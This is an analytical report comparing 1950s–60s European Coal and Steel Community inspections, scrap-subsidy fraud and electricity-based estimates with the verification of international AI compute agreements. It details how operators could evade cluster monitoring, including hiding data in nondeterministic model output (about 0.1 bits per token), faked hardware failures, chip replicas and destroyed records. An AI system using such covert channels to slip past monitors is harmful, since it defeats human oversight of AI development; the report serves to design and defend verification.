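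By 1984 inspectors had considerably wider powers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision No 379/84/ECSC of 15 February 1984* (1984), they needed only a written authorization stating the purpose of the check. They could enter any premises, land or vehicles belonging to the firm or to anyone else storing its records. They could copy documents and computer files and demand explanations on the spot. They could also look through the books to select the relevant ones, a choice the company had made at Brescia. Inspectors could use only the records that served the purpose of the check, but they had to see others to identify them.

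Powers like these have continued to face legal objections. A law review note, *National Panasonic* (1981), criticized a ruling that let the Commission inspect firms without warning under the European Community's general competition rules, arguing that it significantly harmed privacy and due process. In February 2025 the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) held that tax inspections of Italian business premises had violated the right to respect for home and correspondence. A compute agreement that borrowed domestic inspection powers, as Article 86 did, would also inherit their legal weaknesses.

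### Data centres with a closed section

A large data centre may use the same kind of chip to train models, answer customers' queries and run secret government work. An agreement might cover only the training, and a state would probably insist on keeping inspectors away from its military work. The verifier would then be in the same position as the experts at Brescia.

If only half of a site's 20,000 H100 chips were open to inspection, the closed half could pass the European threshold within a month. The records for the open half would still be complete and accurate.

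One response is to limit the size of the closed section. A group of 500 H100s would need about 19 months to reach the same threshold, so an agreement could exempt a few hundred chips without giving up much, provided somebody counted them. The agreement would also have to limit the number of exemptions, since twenty groups of 500 contain 10,000 chips.

Another option is to keep the two kinds of work apart, as the Brescia company did. If each had its own building, chips and cables, a verifier could stay out of the closed building and check that no work passed between the two. This helps only if the agreement permits whatever the closed building can do by itself. The separation would also be easier to undo than it was at Brescia, because a machine shop cannot make steel, whereas an operator can switch a chip from answering queries to training by loading different software.

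The remaining option is to examine everything while concealing the content from the examiner. The ECSC's duty of secrecy, backed by compensation for leaks, helped persuade the President of the Court not to suspend the Brescia order. Such a duty would reassure an AI developer much less. A competitor that obtains a copy of a trained model can run it at once, and damages would not get the copy back. There may also be no court that could award damages between hostile states. A private auditor, whose checks the Court of Justice treated as the High Authority's own, would still be a person who sees the secrets.

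### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data centre without showing it to the verifier. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The scheme has five steps:

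1. All traffic between the cluster and the outside world passes through the device.
2. A filter overwrites the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot signal through their timing.
3. The device computes hashes of the content.
4. The verifier receives the hashes and nothing else, and the operator stores the original data.
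5. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and reports whether the results agree.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre with a passive splitter, which gives the operator a copy of the light so it can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The filter needs random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

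The verifier needs to examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a random sample of *k* records includes at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic the site handles. The calculation assumes that the verifier can pick any record without giving a reason. Roemer's rule for price checks, which required grounds for suspicion in the particular case, would rule out random sampling.

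Hashes would also help with the problem at Röchling. If an operator deleted its data, the verifier would still have a dated hash that the operator could not match. If a state refused to send records of military work to the secure facility, the verifier would know how many of the sampled records were being withheld. The agreement would have to specify how many refusals were allowed, and the verifier could not learn from the hashes what the missing records contained.

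The device is meant to keep the results of secret computation from leaving the cluster, though it does not prevent the computation itself. It is a serious obstacle if the result is a large model that people elsewhere want to use, but a much smaller one if the result is a short answer or the model's users are inside the monitored boundary. A military unit with terminals in the building could use a secret model without sending anything through the device. The boundary would have to exclude such users, or the verifier would need more instruments inside it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest taps on the cluster's internal network, but leave the details to later work.

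### Remaining leaks and untested parts

The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the text that AI models produce. When the secure facility repeats a computation, it may not get exactly the same words, because chips can round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity of this channel at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that gives:

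200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

In the worst case, where the cluster runs at full capacity and the cheat controls all its output, a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) could leave the cluster in about 2.3 days. A leak that fast would defeat the purpose of the device.

The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Some software can already do this when the hardware, programs and grouping of queries stay the same, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released code that does it for a leading production model. An operator would have to log these conditions so that the facility could reproduce them. The operator could also send data by faking hardware failures, but far less of it. At a normal failure rate, it could send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing when to cut off its answers, roughly 125 characters of plain text.

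Most of the device's components exist. Financial regulators and military networks use optical taps, traffic filters and hashing hardware. Engineers have built filters that handle 100 gigabits a second, a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data centre. No one has yet tested the complete device empirically. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than such a link. They leave the secure facility and its procedure for repeating computations to other researchers, and they want security specialists to attack the whole design before anyone relies on it.

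The scheme also assumes that the operator has no other way to get data out. An operator could use radio signals, the power line or changes in heat, or an employee could carry out a storage drive. Inspectors would have to guard the site against all of these, and the device does nothing about chips the operator never declared. The next step would be a demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate a small team could build in a few months, with a single server standing in for the cluster.

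## The false certificates for imported scrap

Governments rely mostly on papers that sellers, shippers and customers fill in to learn where AI chips have gone. The High Authority relied on similar papers to learn where scrap metal came from. The disputed records at Brescia were the firm's own, but the crucial document in the scrap case came from a government ministry, and the official who signed it knew it was false.

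### Why a false label paid

Steelmakers melt scrap together with pig iron or in place of it. In the 1950s, scrap from outside the Community and scrap from ship-breaking yards generally cost more than other scrap. The scrap equalization scheme, which ran from 1 April 1954 to the end of November 1958, spread the extra cost over all users. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 14 December 1962* (1962), each firm paid a contribution based on the purchased scrap it used, and this money subsidized firms that bought the two more expensive kinds.

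Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary scrap cost $40 a tonne and imported scrap $60, and that firms used 4 million tonnes of ordinary scrap and 1 million of imported. Lowering the price of imported scrap to $40 would cost $20 million. A contribution of $4 on each of the 5 million tonnes would cover this, so every user would pay $44 a tonne.

If a dealer then sold 1,000 tonnes of ordinary scrap as ship-breaking scrap, the buyer could pay $60 a tonne and claim $20 of it back. The dealer would make an extra $20,000 and the buyer would lose nothing. All the firms in the scheme would share the cost, at 0.4 cents a tonne, which is too little for any one of them to investigate.

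Firms had a much stronger incentive to cheat than under the production levy. Hiding a tonne of steel from the levy saved a firm less than 1 per cent of the steel's value, whereas the false label in this example is worth half the price of the scrap. The false label was also harder to disprove by looking at the goods. An inspector can weigh steel, but cut-up ship's plates look much like other heavy scrap.

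### Who checked the claims

Until August 1958 the High Authority left most of this work to two agencies in Brussels, the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund and the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers. The steel industry ran both, and they had regional offices in every member state. They handled the subsidies, examined the documents that firms sent to support their claims, and decided how to examine them. The High Authority took back the powers of decision on 1 August, two months after the Court ruled in the Meroni cases that the High Authority could not delegate wide discretion to such bodies.

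The scrap users behind the agencies collectively lost money on every false claim, which should have made them careful. But if a regional office rejected a claim, a firm in its own country lost the whole subsidy, while most of the saving went to firms elsewhere. There is no proof that this made any office lenient, but some did neglect their work. In February 1958 the High Authority's vice-president, Dirk Spierenburg, complained to the president of the Fund that regional offices had kept files for too long before passing them on. Some had also ignored the Fund's instructions on inspecting certificates of origin.

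### The Van der Grift affair

A firm that claimed the subsidy for ship-breaking scrap had to show that the metal came from a ship. For scrap from the Netherlands, the Fund accepted a certificate from the Dutch Ministry for Economic Affairs. The head of the ministry's iron and steel department, Mr Van der Grift, issued false certificates for about 22,000 tonnes of ordinary Community scrap in the years up to 1957. The affair also involved Cracau Metalen, a small firm in the port of Vlissingen. According to one of the companies that later sued, the certificates carried a false registration number, which made it look as if originals were on file.

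The same company said the High Authority had admitted to paying out $646,200 in error, or about $29 a tonne. The company believed the true sum was five times greater, which would be $147 a tonne. That is hard to believe for these 22,000 tonnes alone, since scrap sold in the Community for roughly $30 to $45 a tonne in 1961.

The Court's account does not record who discovered the fraud, but it shows that the High Authority was still learning about it long afterwards. Spierenburg's letter dates from February 1958, and two months later the High Authority published an answer to questions from two members of the European parliamentary assembly. According to the suing company, the High Authority did not learn how the ministry issued its certificates until 1959, when the minister explained the procedure to the Dutch parliament.

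Investigators also found frauds that had nothing to do with Van der Grift. The High Authority first officially acknowledged these on 21 December 1959. In April 1961 it published the results of a longer inquiry, *Rapport sur l'action de la Haute Autorite dans le domaine du controle* (1961), as a 58-page annex to its annual report. By then it had found that 229,889 of the 13,018,270 tonnes of imported scrap and scrap treated as imported, or 1.8 per cent, had wrongly received the subsidy. The irregularities varied widely and had occurred in several member states. The High Authority thought the count was probably incomplete, and in December 1961 a report by Alain Poher for the assembly's internal market committee put the figure as high as 252,000 tonnes.

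The famous case therefore accounted for roughly a tenth of the false tonnage. In 1958, an estimate based on that one known scandal would have put the error rate at 0.17 per cent, which was too low by a factor of ten. The later figure is better because it came from a search of the files, but it includes only the tonnage that the searchers could recognize as false.

If the other falsely certified tonnes had earned the same $29, the whole loss would have been about $6.8 million. It is unclear how much the High Authority recovered. It told the Court that it was reclaiming the money and could then correct the contributions of the firms that had overpaid. In April 1961 it could not predict the outcome, because some of its attempts had not yet succeeded. During 1961, with help from private audit firms, it finished the origin checks it could carry out itself. By then the findings had led to civil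 and criminal cases in national courts. The High Authority was still correcting accounts that the Brussels agencies and the regional offices had kept separately.

The assembly concluded that the High Authority should never again set up or authorize such a scheme unless it was convinced that effective preventive checks were in place. It also urged governments to pursue the cases that the High Authority could not pursue itself.

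### The firms' case against the High Authority

Firms that had paid into the scheme wanted compensation from the High Authority for letting the fraud happen. Under Article 40 of the treaty, they had to show that the Authority had committed a fault in carrying out its functions. FERAM was the first to get a ruling, and it lost. The Court of Justice decided the case, *FERAM v High Authority* (Case 23/59), on 17 December 1959, four days before the High Authority acknowledged the other frauds.

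A French ironmaker, Compagnie des Hauts Fourneaux de Chasse, had brought a similar case in July 1959 (Case 33/59). It argued that the High Authority had guaranteed a faultless scheme by declaring in a 1955 decision that it was responsible for the scheme's "regular functioning". It also listed checks that would have prevented the fraud:

- The agencies could have inspected a sample of deliveries, with sworn experts on the spot if necessary.
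- They could have required Cracau Metalen to prove that the ships had really been broken up.
- They could have asked for the ship-breakers' invoices, together with bank documents showing that someone had paid them.
- They could have asked the Dutch ministry for copies of the original certificates.
- The High Authority could have certified the origin of the scrap itself.

Chasse said that even without any of these, the agencies must have noticed that a very small firm was offering more than 22,000 tonnes of ship-breaking scrap in one year. An empty Liberty ship, the standard American cargo ship of the Second World War, weighed roughly 3,500 tonnes, so 22,000 tonnes would have meant breaking up six or seven of them.

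The High Authority replied that the fraud had been unforeseeable and that the false certificates looked genuine in every respect. It also argued that it had no right to supervise a national administration, and that accepting a ministry's certificate did not make the ministry its agent. When Chasse pointed to Spierenburg's letter as an admission of fault, the High Authority answered that any organization can be improved.

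The Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the supposed guarantee was only a political and administrative statement, with no such legal force. Van der Grift had acted as a Dutch official, so the Community was not responsible for his wrongdoing. The Court conceded that abuses lasting several years seemed at first sight to show poor organization. But the ministry was the natural body to issue the certificates, because they were also the legal basis under Dutch law for re-exporting the scrap. It also had a very detailed procedure for establishing the metal's origin beforehand. The Court considered it "excessive" to check a ministry's official documents as long as nothing suggested abuse.

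### Was the Court right?

As a ruling on compensation, the judgment is defensible. Hindsight makes precautions look obvious, and a public body that had to pay for every fraud it failed to prevent would spend much of its budget on damages. Chasse also argued its case badly. When the Court asked in March 1962 which frauds other than the Dutch one showed negligence, Chasse and two other firms referred the judges to the published reports. The Court therefore ruled only on the Van der Grift affair and not on the other nine-tenths of the false tonnage, where there may have been no reputable ministry to hold responsible.

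The judgment is much weaker as advice on how to design a check. The Dutch procedure may have been very thorough, but a procedure only restrains people who have to follow it, and Van der Grift ran the department. The High Authority's remark that the certificates looked genuine counts against its own system, because it means nobody could have detected the fraud by reading them.

Some of the checks on Chasse's list would have worked better than others. A request for the original certificates would have gone to the ministry, quite possibly to Van der Grift's department. Bank documents and visits to the yard would have been better, because the evidence would have come from people outside his chain of command. Comparing the volume of scrap with the dealer's size would have been the easiest check, and the Court did not address it directly. The volume would have looked less suspicious if it was spread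 over several years. Chasse put all 22,000 tonnes in one year, but the Court described abuses over several years, and two ships a year would have attracted less attention than six or seven.

Sampling would have avoided the difficulty that troubled the Court most because, like a routine visit, it does not involve accusing anyone. If 1.8 per cent of deliveries were false, and an inspector could recognize a false one on sight, checking a random sample of 100 would have about an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one.

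### Smuggled chips and their paperwork

Export controls create the same sort of price difference as the scrap subsidy. A buyer in China will pay extra for an advanced AI chip that it cannot legally import, so a dealer gains by declaring a different destination. American cases from 2025 and 2026 include several methods similar to those used in the scrap fraud.

In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The four had allegedly delivered 400 A100s, a model older than the H100, after buying them through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that did no real estate business. The following month the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a larger case. They had used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of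 H100 and H200 chips.

The second case is far more important than the first. At about $30,000 a chip, it involved some 5,000 chips, which together could reach the European threshold in about two months. The 400 A100s in the first case would need more than six years.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a third case, the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped servers to China when inspectors came to check the machines at their declared location. The conspirators put out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

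The American rules on what a seller has to check resemble the Court's standard in Chasse. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid learning about them. But it has no general duty to track the chips if there are no warning signs. That leaves a large gap, because a few major distributors sell to many small resellers around the world.

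The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces these controls, has too few staff to close the gap alone. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose that accredited private auditors, or the exporters themselves, do much of the checking. The scrap scheme is a reason for caution about relying on exporters. Its agencies belonged to an industry that lost money from fraud, yet some of their offices failed to follow instructions. An exporter makes money on each sale, so it has a stronger incentive to overlook a doubtful customer. Auditors would be better, provided the exporter could not choose them.

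### What different checks would catch

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that could be in use within about a year. The simplest is to trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. They rate its effectiveness as low and expect it to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Matching documents from several companies is still better than reading a single certificate, because a forger has to alter all of them consistently.

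They rate site visits highly, but a visit's value depends on the list the inspector brings. BIS's records show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, not how many should be in the building today, and most customers don't have to keep an inventory. An inspector without a list can still notice that a building is too small for the chips supposedly inside, which is Chasse's point about the small dealer. To guard against replicas, inspectors would check that the servers run and examine the labels for tampering. The strongest test, which had no equivalent for scrap, is to authenticate a working chip using the secret cryptographic key its maker built into it.

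Live video is cheaper and easier to fake, since AI can now generate convincing footage of a server room in real time. Auditors can counter this with unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video methods as medium.

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

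That figure also suggests how much the method could detect. A site with 10,000 chips would already replace about 45 a year. If BIS requested another 45, and 5 per cent of the site's chips were missing, the chance of at least one request falling on a missing chip would be about 90 per cent. If only 1 per cent were missing, the chance would be 36 per cent. Return requests are therefore good at finding the loss of a whole shipment, but BIS would have to make far more of them to find slow theft reliably.

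The last method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends a challenge, and the chip replies using its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

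An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The more serious risks are that someone takes over the trusted server or uses unusually fast private lines to exploit a system that assumes ordinary internet delays. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026.

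The table applies these methods to three kinds of deception.

| Check | Chips diverted before delivery | Replicas at the declared site | Chips moved to a secret site in the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Yes, unless someone forges the receipts | No | No |
| Site visit | Yes, if the inspector knows what should be there | Only if the inspector tests the machines | Yes, if the inspector checks serial numbers |
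| Live video | Yes, if the picture is genuine | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Return request | Yes | Yes, if staff can recognize a replica | Doubtful, as the owner may have time to fetch the chip |
| Response time | Only once the chip should be running | Yes, as a replica has no key | No, if the two sites are close together |

Measuring response times would have been the best protection against the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the replicas could not have responded and the real servers would have responded too slowly from China. But none of these methods would reveal that a customer in China was using a legal chip in Malaysia over the internet. To detect that, a verifier has to check who the cloud company's customers are and what they do with the chips. One suggestion is to compare a customer's declared use with its ordinary business. That comparison would have raised doubts about Janford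 Realtor, although Avellar and Grunewald give the method a low rating in general.

The scrap scheme could survive an error rate that would be far too high for a compute agreement. If 1.8 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were somewhere other than their papers stated, about 360,000 would be missing, enough for 36 clusters of 10,000. This calculation applies the scrap figure to chips and is not an estimate of actual smuggling. The High Authority could also reclaim a subsidy from a cheat years later and adjust everyone's contributions, but a developer that has finished a forbidden training run already has the model.

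### When the government wants the deception

The Dutch government showed no sign of wanting to deceive its partners. Van der Grift misused his position, the minister answered for it in parliament, and the High Authority could ask Dutch courts to deal with the culprits. A compute agreement would also have to work when a government hides chips on purpose, which it might do to get an advanced model for its armed forces.

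Such a government could do everything that Van der Grift did. Its officials would put the originals on file at the ministry. State banks and customs officers could supply matching documents, and the police could keep visitors away from any building the government wanted to hide. Of the checks on Chasse's list, only those that foreigners carry out in person would still be useful. The Court trusted a ministry because it was best placed to verify the facts. In this case the ministry would also be best placed to falsify them, which is a reason to distrust its certificate.

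A government's declaration would still have some use. It commits the state to a specific number of chips in specific places, and if another country later finds one of those serial numbers elsewhere, the state has to explain a false statement instead of an omission. But a declaration should not be enough by itself. An agreement could specify in advance that inspectors will check every party's certificates at random.

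The better evidence would come from outside the country. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a registry of new chips, backed by a presumption against transferring any to unmonitored sites. The receiving state could not falsify the factory's count of its sales. But it could intercept chips during transport, which Koopmanschap and Barten note becomes easier as fewer chips are needed for a violation. A new registry also wouldn't help much with chips that were already in the country when it began.

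Response times are less useful here than against smugglers. They can show that a chip has not crossed a border, but if a government moved it to a secret site 50 kilometres from the declared one, the reply would take only half a millisecond longer. The government could also refuse to let foreign servers operate nearby.

The International Atomic Energy Agency made a related mistake in Iraq. Its early inspections focused on particular facilities, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors of AI chips could similarly compare a state's declared total with foreign sales records, electricity supplies and intelligence, and visit if the total seemed too low, even if every certificate was in order.

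## Estimating hidden scrap from electricity use

Electricity use is a useful check on a declaration when an independent power company reads the meter. The High Authority used this check to settle the accounts of the scrap scheme, in which each firm paid a contribution on the bought scrap it declared. Some Italian steelworks had no books left to support their declarations, but they had melted their scrap in electric furnaces, and a furnace's electricity use gives a rough idea of how much steel it has made.

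### The Leone steelworks

Acciaieria ing. A. Leone was a steelworks at Borgaro Torinese, near Turin. Its owner, Vittorio Leone, died in March 1956 and left it to his wife, Emilia Barge. The European Court of Justice's *Barge v High Authority* (Case 18/62, 1963) describes how the evidence disappeared. In October 1957 the High Authority billed the works 40.4 million lire, about $65,000, but it addressed the decision to the dead owner and later had to revoke it. In February 1958 Barge sold the works to Ferriere di Borgaro, a company whose directors, by her own account, included her father and brother.

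The High Authority then sent a private audit firm, Fiduciaire Suisse, to check Leone's books, which the buyer now held. The High Authority said that in July 1958 the auditors found 3,338 tonnes of undeclared scrap in a book of raw materials covering April 1955 to January 1957. When they returned in October 1960, the buyer told them it had destroyed all of Leone's accounts. Barge disputed this version of the inspections.

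Without the accounts, the High Authority made an estimated assessment, a liability calculated from indirect evidence. It had a figure for the electricity that the furnaces used from February 1957 to January 1958. A committee of experts had advised that a five-tonne furnace like Leone's used at most 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each tonne of steel, and the High Authority reckoned that a tonne of steel took 1.08 tonnes of scrap. The calculation was short:

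10,137,900 kWh ÷ 900 kWh per tonne ≈ 11,264 tonnes of steel

11,264 tonnes × 1.08 ≈ 12,166 tonnes of scrap

Leone had declared 3,513 tonnes for those twelve months. The High Authority had no electricity figure for the previous sixteen months, October 1955 to January 1957, so it assumed that the works had used scrap at the monthly rate it had estimated for the later period. This gave 16,220 tonnes, against 5,174 declared. Barge had sold the entire works for 25 million lire, and in May 1962 the High Authority charged her 186.4 million lire on the combined total of 28,386 tonnes.

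Using the maximum electricity consumption per tonne favoured the firm, because the more electricity a furnace needs for each tonne, the less steel it can make from a given amount. If Leone's furnaces had needed only 700 kWh per tonne, the same electricity would have made about 14,480 tonnes of steel from 15,640 tonnes of scrap, and Barge would have owed 29 per cent more for that year.

The High Authority therefore argued that its method could undercharge a firm but not overcharge it. Barge answered that undercharging was also wrong, since every user of scrap shared the cost of the scheme. That is true, but undercharging would have benefited her. Her better objection was that an old furnace fed with poor scrap might need more electricity than the experts' maximum.

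### What the Court accepted

Barge also challenged the use of private auditors, arguing that a private company's employees could not exercise the powers of public officials and that the High Authority had never formally delegated any powers to them. The European Court of Justice disagreed. Article 47 allowed the High Authority to have checks made, so it could instruct anyone it thought suitable, and in doing so it exercised its powers rather than delegating them. The auditors had gathered only facts, which the firm was free to disprove. Just over two years later, in *Macchiorlati Dalmas & Figli SAS v High Authority of the ECSC* (1966), the Court left the choice of private inspectors to the High Authority and limited judicial review to the results of their checks.

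The judges also accepted the figure of 900 kWh. Barge pointed out that the experts all came from large companies and had not agreed on everything. Her own six experts considered electricity only one of many factors. The Court replied that such specialists worked at large companies, and that the High Authority had never claimed its method was exact. A firm could always avoid an estimate by producing its real figures. A firm that argued its furnace was unusual had to give details, and Barge had made only a vague claim.

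In effect, a firm without records had to prove the estimate wrong. The High Authority also did not have to hear the firm before making the estimate, because the Court regarded an estimate as a way to determine what a firm owed, not as a penalty.

This approach was generous to the High Authority. The 1962 decision stated that its electricity figure, 10,137,900 kWh, came from the power company's invoices. When the judges asked, the High Authority admitted that it had no invoices for the period. An official of Turin's municipal power company had given the number orally to one of the auditors. The Court accepted the figure because nothing Barge produced contradicted it.

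Later rulings by the European Court of Justice put some of the burden back on the High Authority. Under *Acciaierie San Michele SpA (in liquidation) v High Authority of the ECSC* (1967), it had to prove that a firm had failed to supply the necessary information, or proof of it, before it could make an estimate. Firms owed no contribution on their own offcuts and faulty castings, which they melted down along with the scrap they bought. *Ferriera Ernesto Preo e Figli v High Authority of the ECSC* (1966) required the High Authority to state and justify the percentage it deducted for this material, so that firms could contest it.

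The rulings give a workable order of proof for a compute agreement. The verifier first shows that a developer's records are missing or inadequate, then publishes the coefficients behind its own estimate, and accepts the developer's evidence wherever it is better. The experts on those coefficients would probably work for the largest developers, as the furnace experts worked for the largest steelmakers, and a smaller developer with older chips would have the same complaint as Barge.

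### What the Court annulled

In March 1963 the Court ordered Barge to produce the electricity invoices, or copies of them. She asked the power company, which replied that it had billed Leone for 13,475,200 kWh for its furnaces. The High Authority said this covered October 1955 to April 1957. Subtracting 2,358,000 kWh for the last three months left 11,117,200 kWh for the sixteen months for which the High Authority had relied on assumptions.

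The High Authority's coefficients give about 13,340 tonnes of scrap, though the Court did not calculate a new tonnage itself. The extrapolated figure of 16,220 tonnes was 22 per cent higher. Barge had warned that the furnaces might not have worked as hard in the earlier period, and the bills supported her, showing average use of about 695,000 kWh a month, compared with 845,000 in the year from which the High Authority had extrapolated.

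The European Court of Justice annulled the assessment for those sixteen months, even though the High Authority did not have the bills when it made its decision. The Court held that extrapolation is justified only when no other information exists. Barge still had to pay the costs of the case because she could have asked the power company for the figures before suing.

Even after her success, the estimate of 13,340 tonnes was 2.6 times the 5,174 that Leone's works had declared. For that declaration to be accurate, the furnaces would have needed about 2,320 kWh per tonne of steel. An estimate with an error of 22 per cent is poor for calculating a tax but adequate for detecting a discrepancy of this size.

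The book of raw materials that the auditors reportedly saw in 1958 suggests a smaller discrepancy. It showed 3,338 undeclared tonnes over twenty-two months, whereas the electricity use implies about 8,170 over sixteen. Either the book omitted scrap too, or the furnaces used much more power per tonne than the experts allowed for. If the book was complete and all 3,338 tonnes belonged to the sixteen months, the furnaces needed roughly 1,410 kWh per tonne. Even then, the firm had declared at most about three-fifths of its scrap.

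### Whose electricity was it?

The High Authority made a new assessment in March 1964, and Barge sued again (Case 14/64). According to Roemer's opinion to the Court, she objected that 12 per cent of her scrap came from her own works, not the 5 per cent the High Authority assumed, and that the furnaces had also produced steel castings, for which scrap was exempt. Changing the 5 per cent to 12 would have lowered the total only slightly. Castings could have explained the whole gap only if they had used about three-fifths of the electricity.

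Her main argument concerned the other period, February 1957 to January 1958. She said she stopped production on 1 May 1957, dismissed her workers and ended her electricity contract. The High Authority had itself told the Court in the earlier case that the contract passed to Ferriere di Borgaro that April. About 77 per cent of the electricity for those twelve months was therefore used after the transfer. If Barge was right, the High Authority had charged her for scrap that another company melted. The electricity from February to April corresponds to only about 2,830 tonnes, less than Leone had declared for the year.

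Roemer advised the Court to reject her case and considered this argument inadmissible, because the 1963 judgment had settled the assessment for those twelve months. Both sides were still disputing the closing date in the European Court of Justice's *Gualco v Commission* (1965). The surviving half of the assessment thus depended on a number given orally and on an unresolved question about who was running the furnaces. A meter measures the electricity passing through a connection, and the verifier needs other records to establish who used it.

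Merlini, another Italian steelmaker, gave the High Authority somewhat better evidence (Case 108/63). It had stopped production in February 1957 and could not supply all the documents the inspectors wanted. As Roemer explained, the High Authority took part of Merlini's electricity consumption from documents and worked out the rest from bills entered in its accounts. The High Authority then compared the steel output it had estimated from that consumption with the capacity of the furnaces. Output cannot exceed capacity, so this check would have exposed an estimate that was far too high, but not one that was moderately wrong.

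### The firms that destroyed their bills

On 27 November 1961 the High Authority wrote to a group of steelmakers with electric furnaces and asked for every electricity bill from April 1954 to November 1958. The firms had to certify that the bills covered all the power they had used, and to ask the power company for copies of any bills they no longer had. They did not comply, so on 23 February 1962 the High Authority issued binding decisions with a deadline of fifteen days.

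The firms instead went to the European Court of Justice. In *San Michele v High Authority* (1962), they argued, among other things, that electricity use was not a reliable basis for calculating scrap and that the High Authority could not make them send the documents to Luxembourg. They lost on 14 December. Four days later the High Authority fined them 0.5 per cent of annual turnover, half the maximum under Article 47, and added a penalty for each further day of delay.

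By then the documents no longer existed. The firms had told the High Authority in September 1962 that they had destroyed their accounting records. One firm still had some of its records when the binding decision arrived in February and destroyed them in October, during its own lawsuit. The firms argued that they had already been inspected repeatedly and that inspectors had instructions to go back no more than three years. Roemer rejected both excuses in his opinion on the fines (Cases 2 to 10/63). The firms destroyed the records after the letters of November 1961, so they knew that the High Authority planned a thorough new check.

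Nevertheless, his advice would have left most of the firms better off for having destroyed their papers early. He reasoned that a firm that no longer had the documents had a duty to ask the power company urgently for copies, and that failing to ask was a lesser offence than withholding papers it still had. He therefore recommended lower fines for all the firms except the one that had kept some records until October. He also recommended annulling the daily penalties for every firm, because they would keep accumulating until the copies reached Luxembourg, and a firm could not control how quickly a power company answered.

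The legal reasoning is fair to each firm, but it produces a bad rule. The High Authority had punished the firms for failing to hand over documents, not for destroying them, and the law on how long they had to keep their accounts was unclear. Its 1964 decision on price checks was better because it required firms to keep their sales records, so destroying them would be a breach. The European Court of Justice ruled in *San Michele v High Authority* (1963) on 16 December, the same day as *Barge*, and dealt separately with annulling the fines, reducing them and annulling the daily penalties. Any reduction in the fines would have made destroying documents more attractive than the calculation below suggests.

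### When does destroying records pay?

Let *T* be the contribution that complete records would prove, *E* the contribution that the authority can estimate without them, and *F* the fine for not producing them. Destroying the records pays when:

*E* + *F* < *T*

On the Leone figures, Barge's assessment works out at about 6,570 lire per tonne of scrap, or 7,090 lire per tonne of steel. If steel sold for 60,000 lire a tonne, an assumed round figure, the contribution was about 12 per cent of turnover. The fine depended on a single year's turnover, but the scheme's bills covered 56 months. Over that time, a firm with steady output would have owed about 55 per cent of one year's turnover in contributions.

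If the firm's furnaces needed 800 kWh per tonne and the authority used the experts' maximum of 900, the estimate would be 11 per cent too low, which would save the firm about 6 per cent of a year's turnover. The fine was 0.5 per cent of turnover and could not have exceeded 1 per cent. Even at the highest daily rate the treaty allowed, the penalty would have taken more than a year to remove the remaining gain. The firm had a further reason to destroy its records, because complete ones might also have proved that it had knowingly filed false returns, which carried a separate fine.

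The estimate was a much stronger deterrent than the fine, however. If the High Authority had accepted declarations when the books were missing, a firm that under-declared as heavily as Leone appears to have would have kept about a third of a year's turnover. Charging it on the electricity estimate would have recovered more than four-fifths of that. But the estimate was no use against a company that could not pay its debts. Merlini's ordinary creditors received 40 per cent of what it owed them, and the High Authority assured the Court that it would not try to collect its claim in full.

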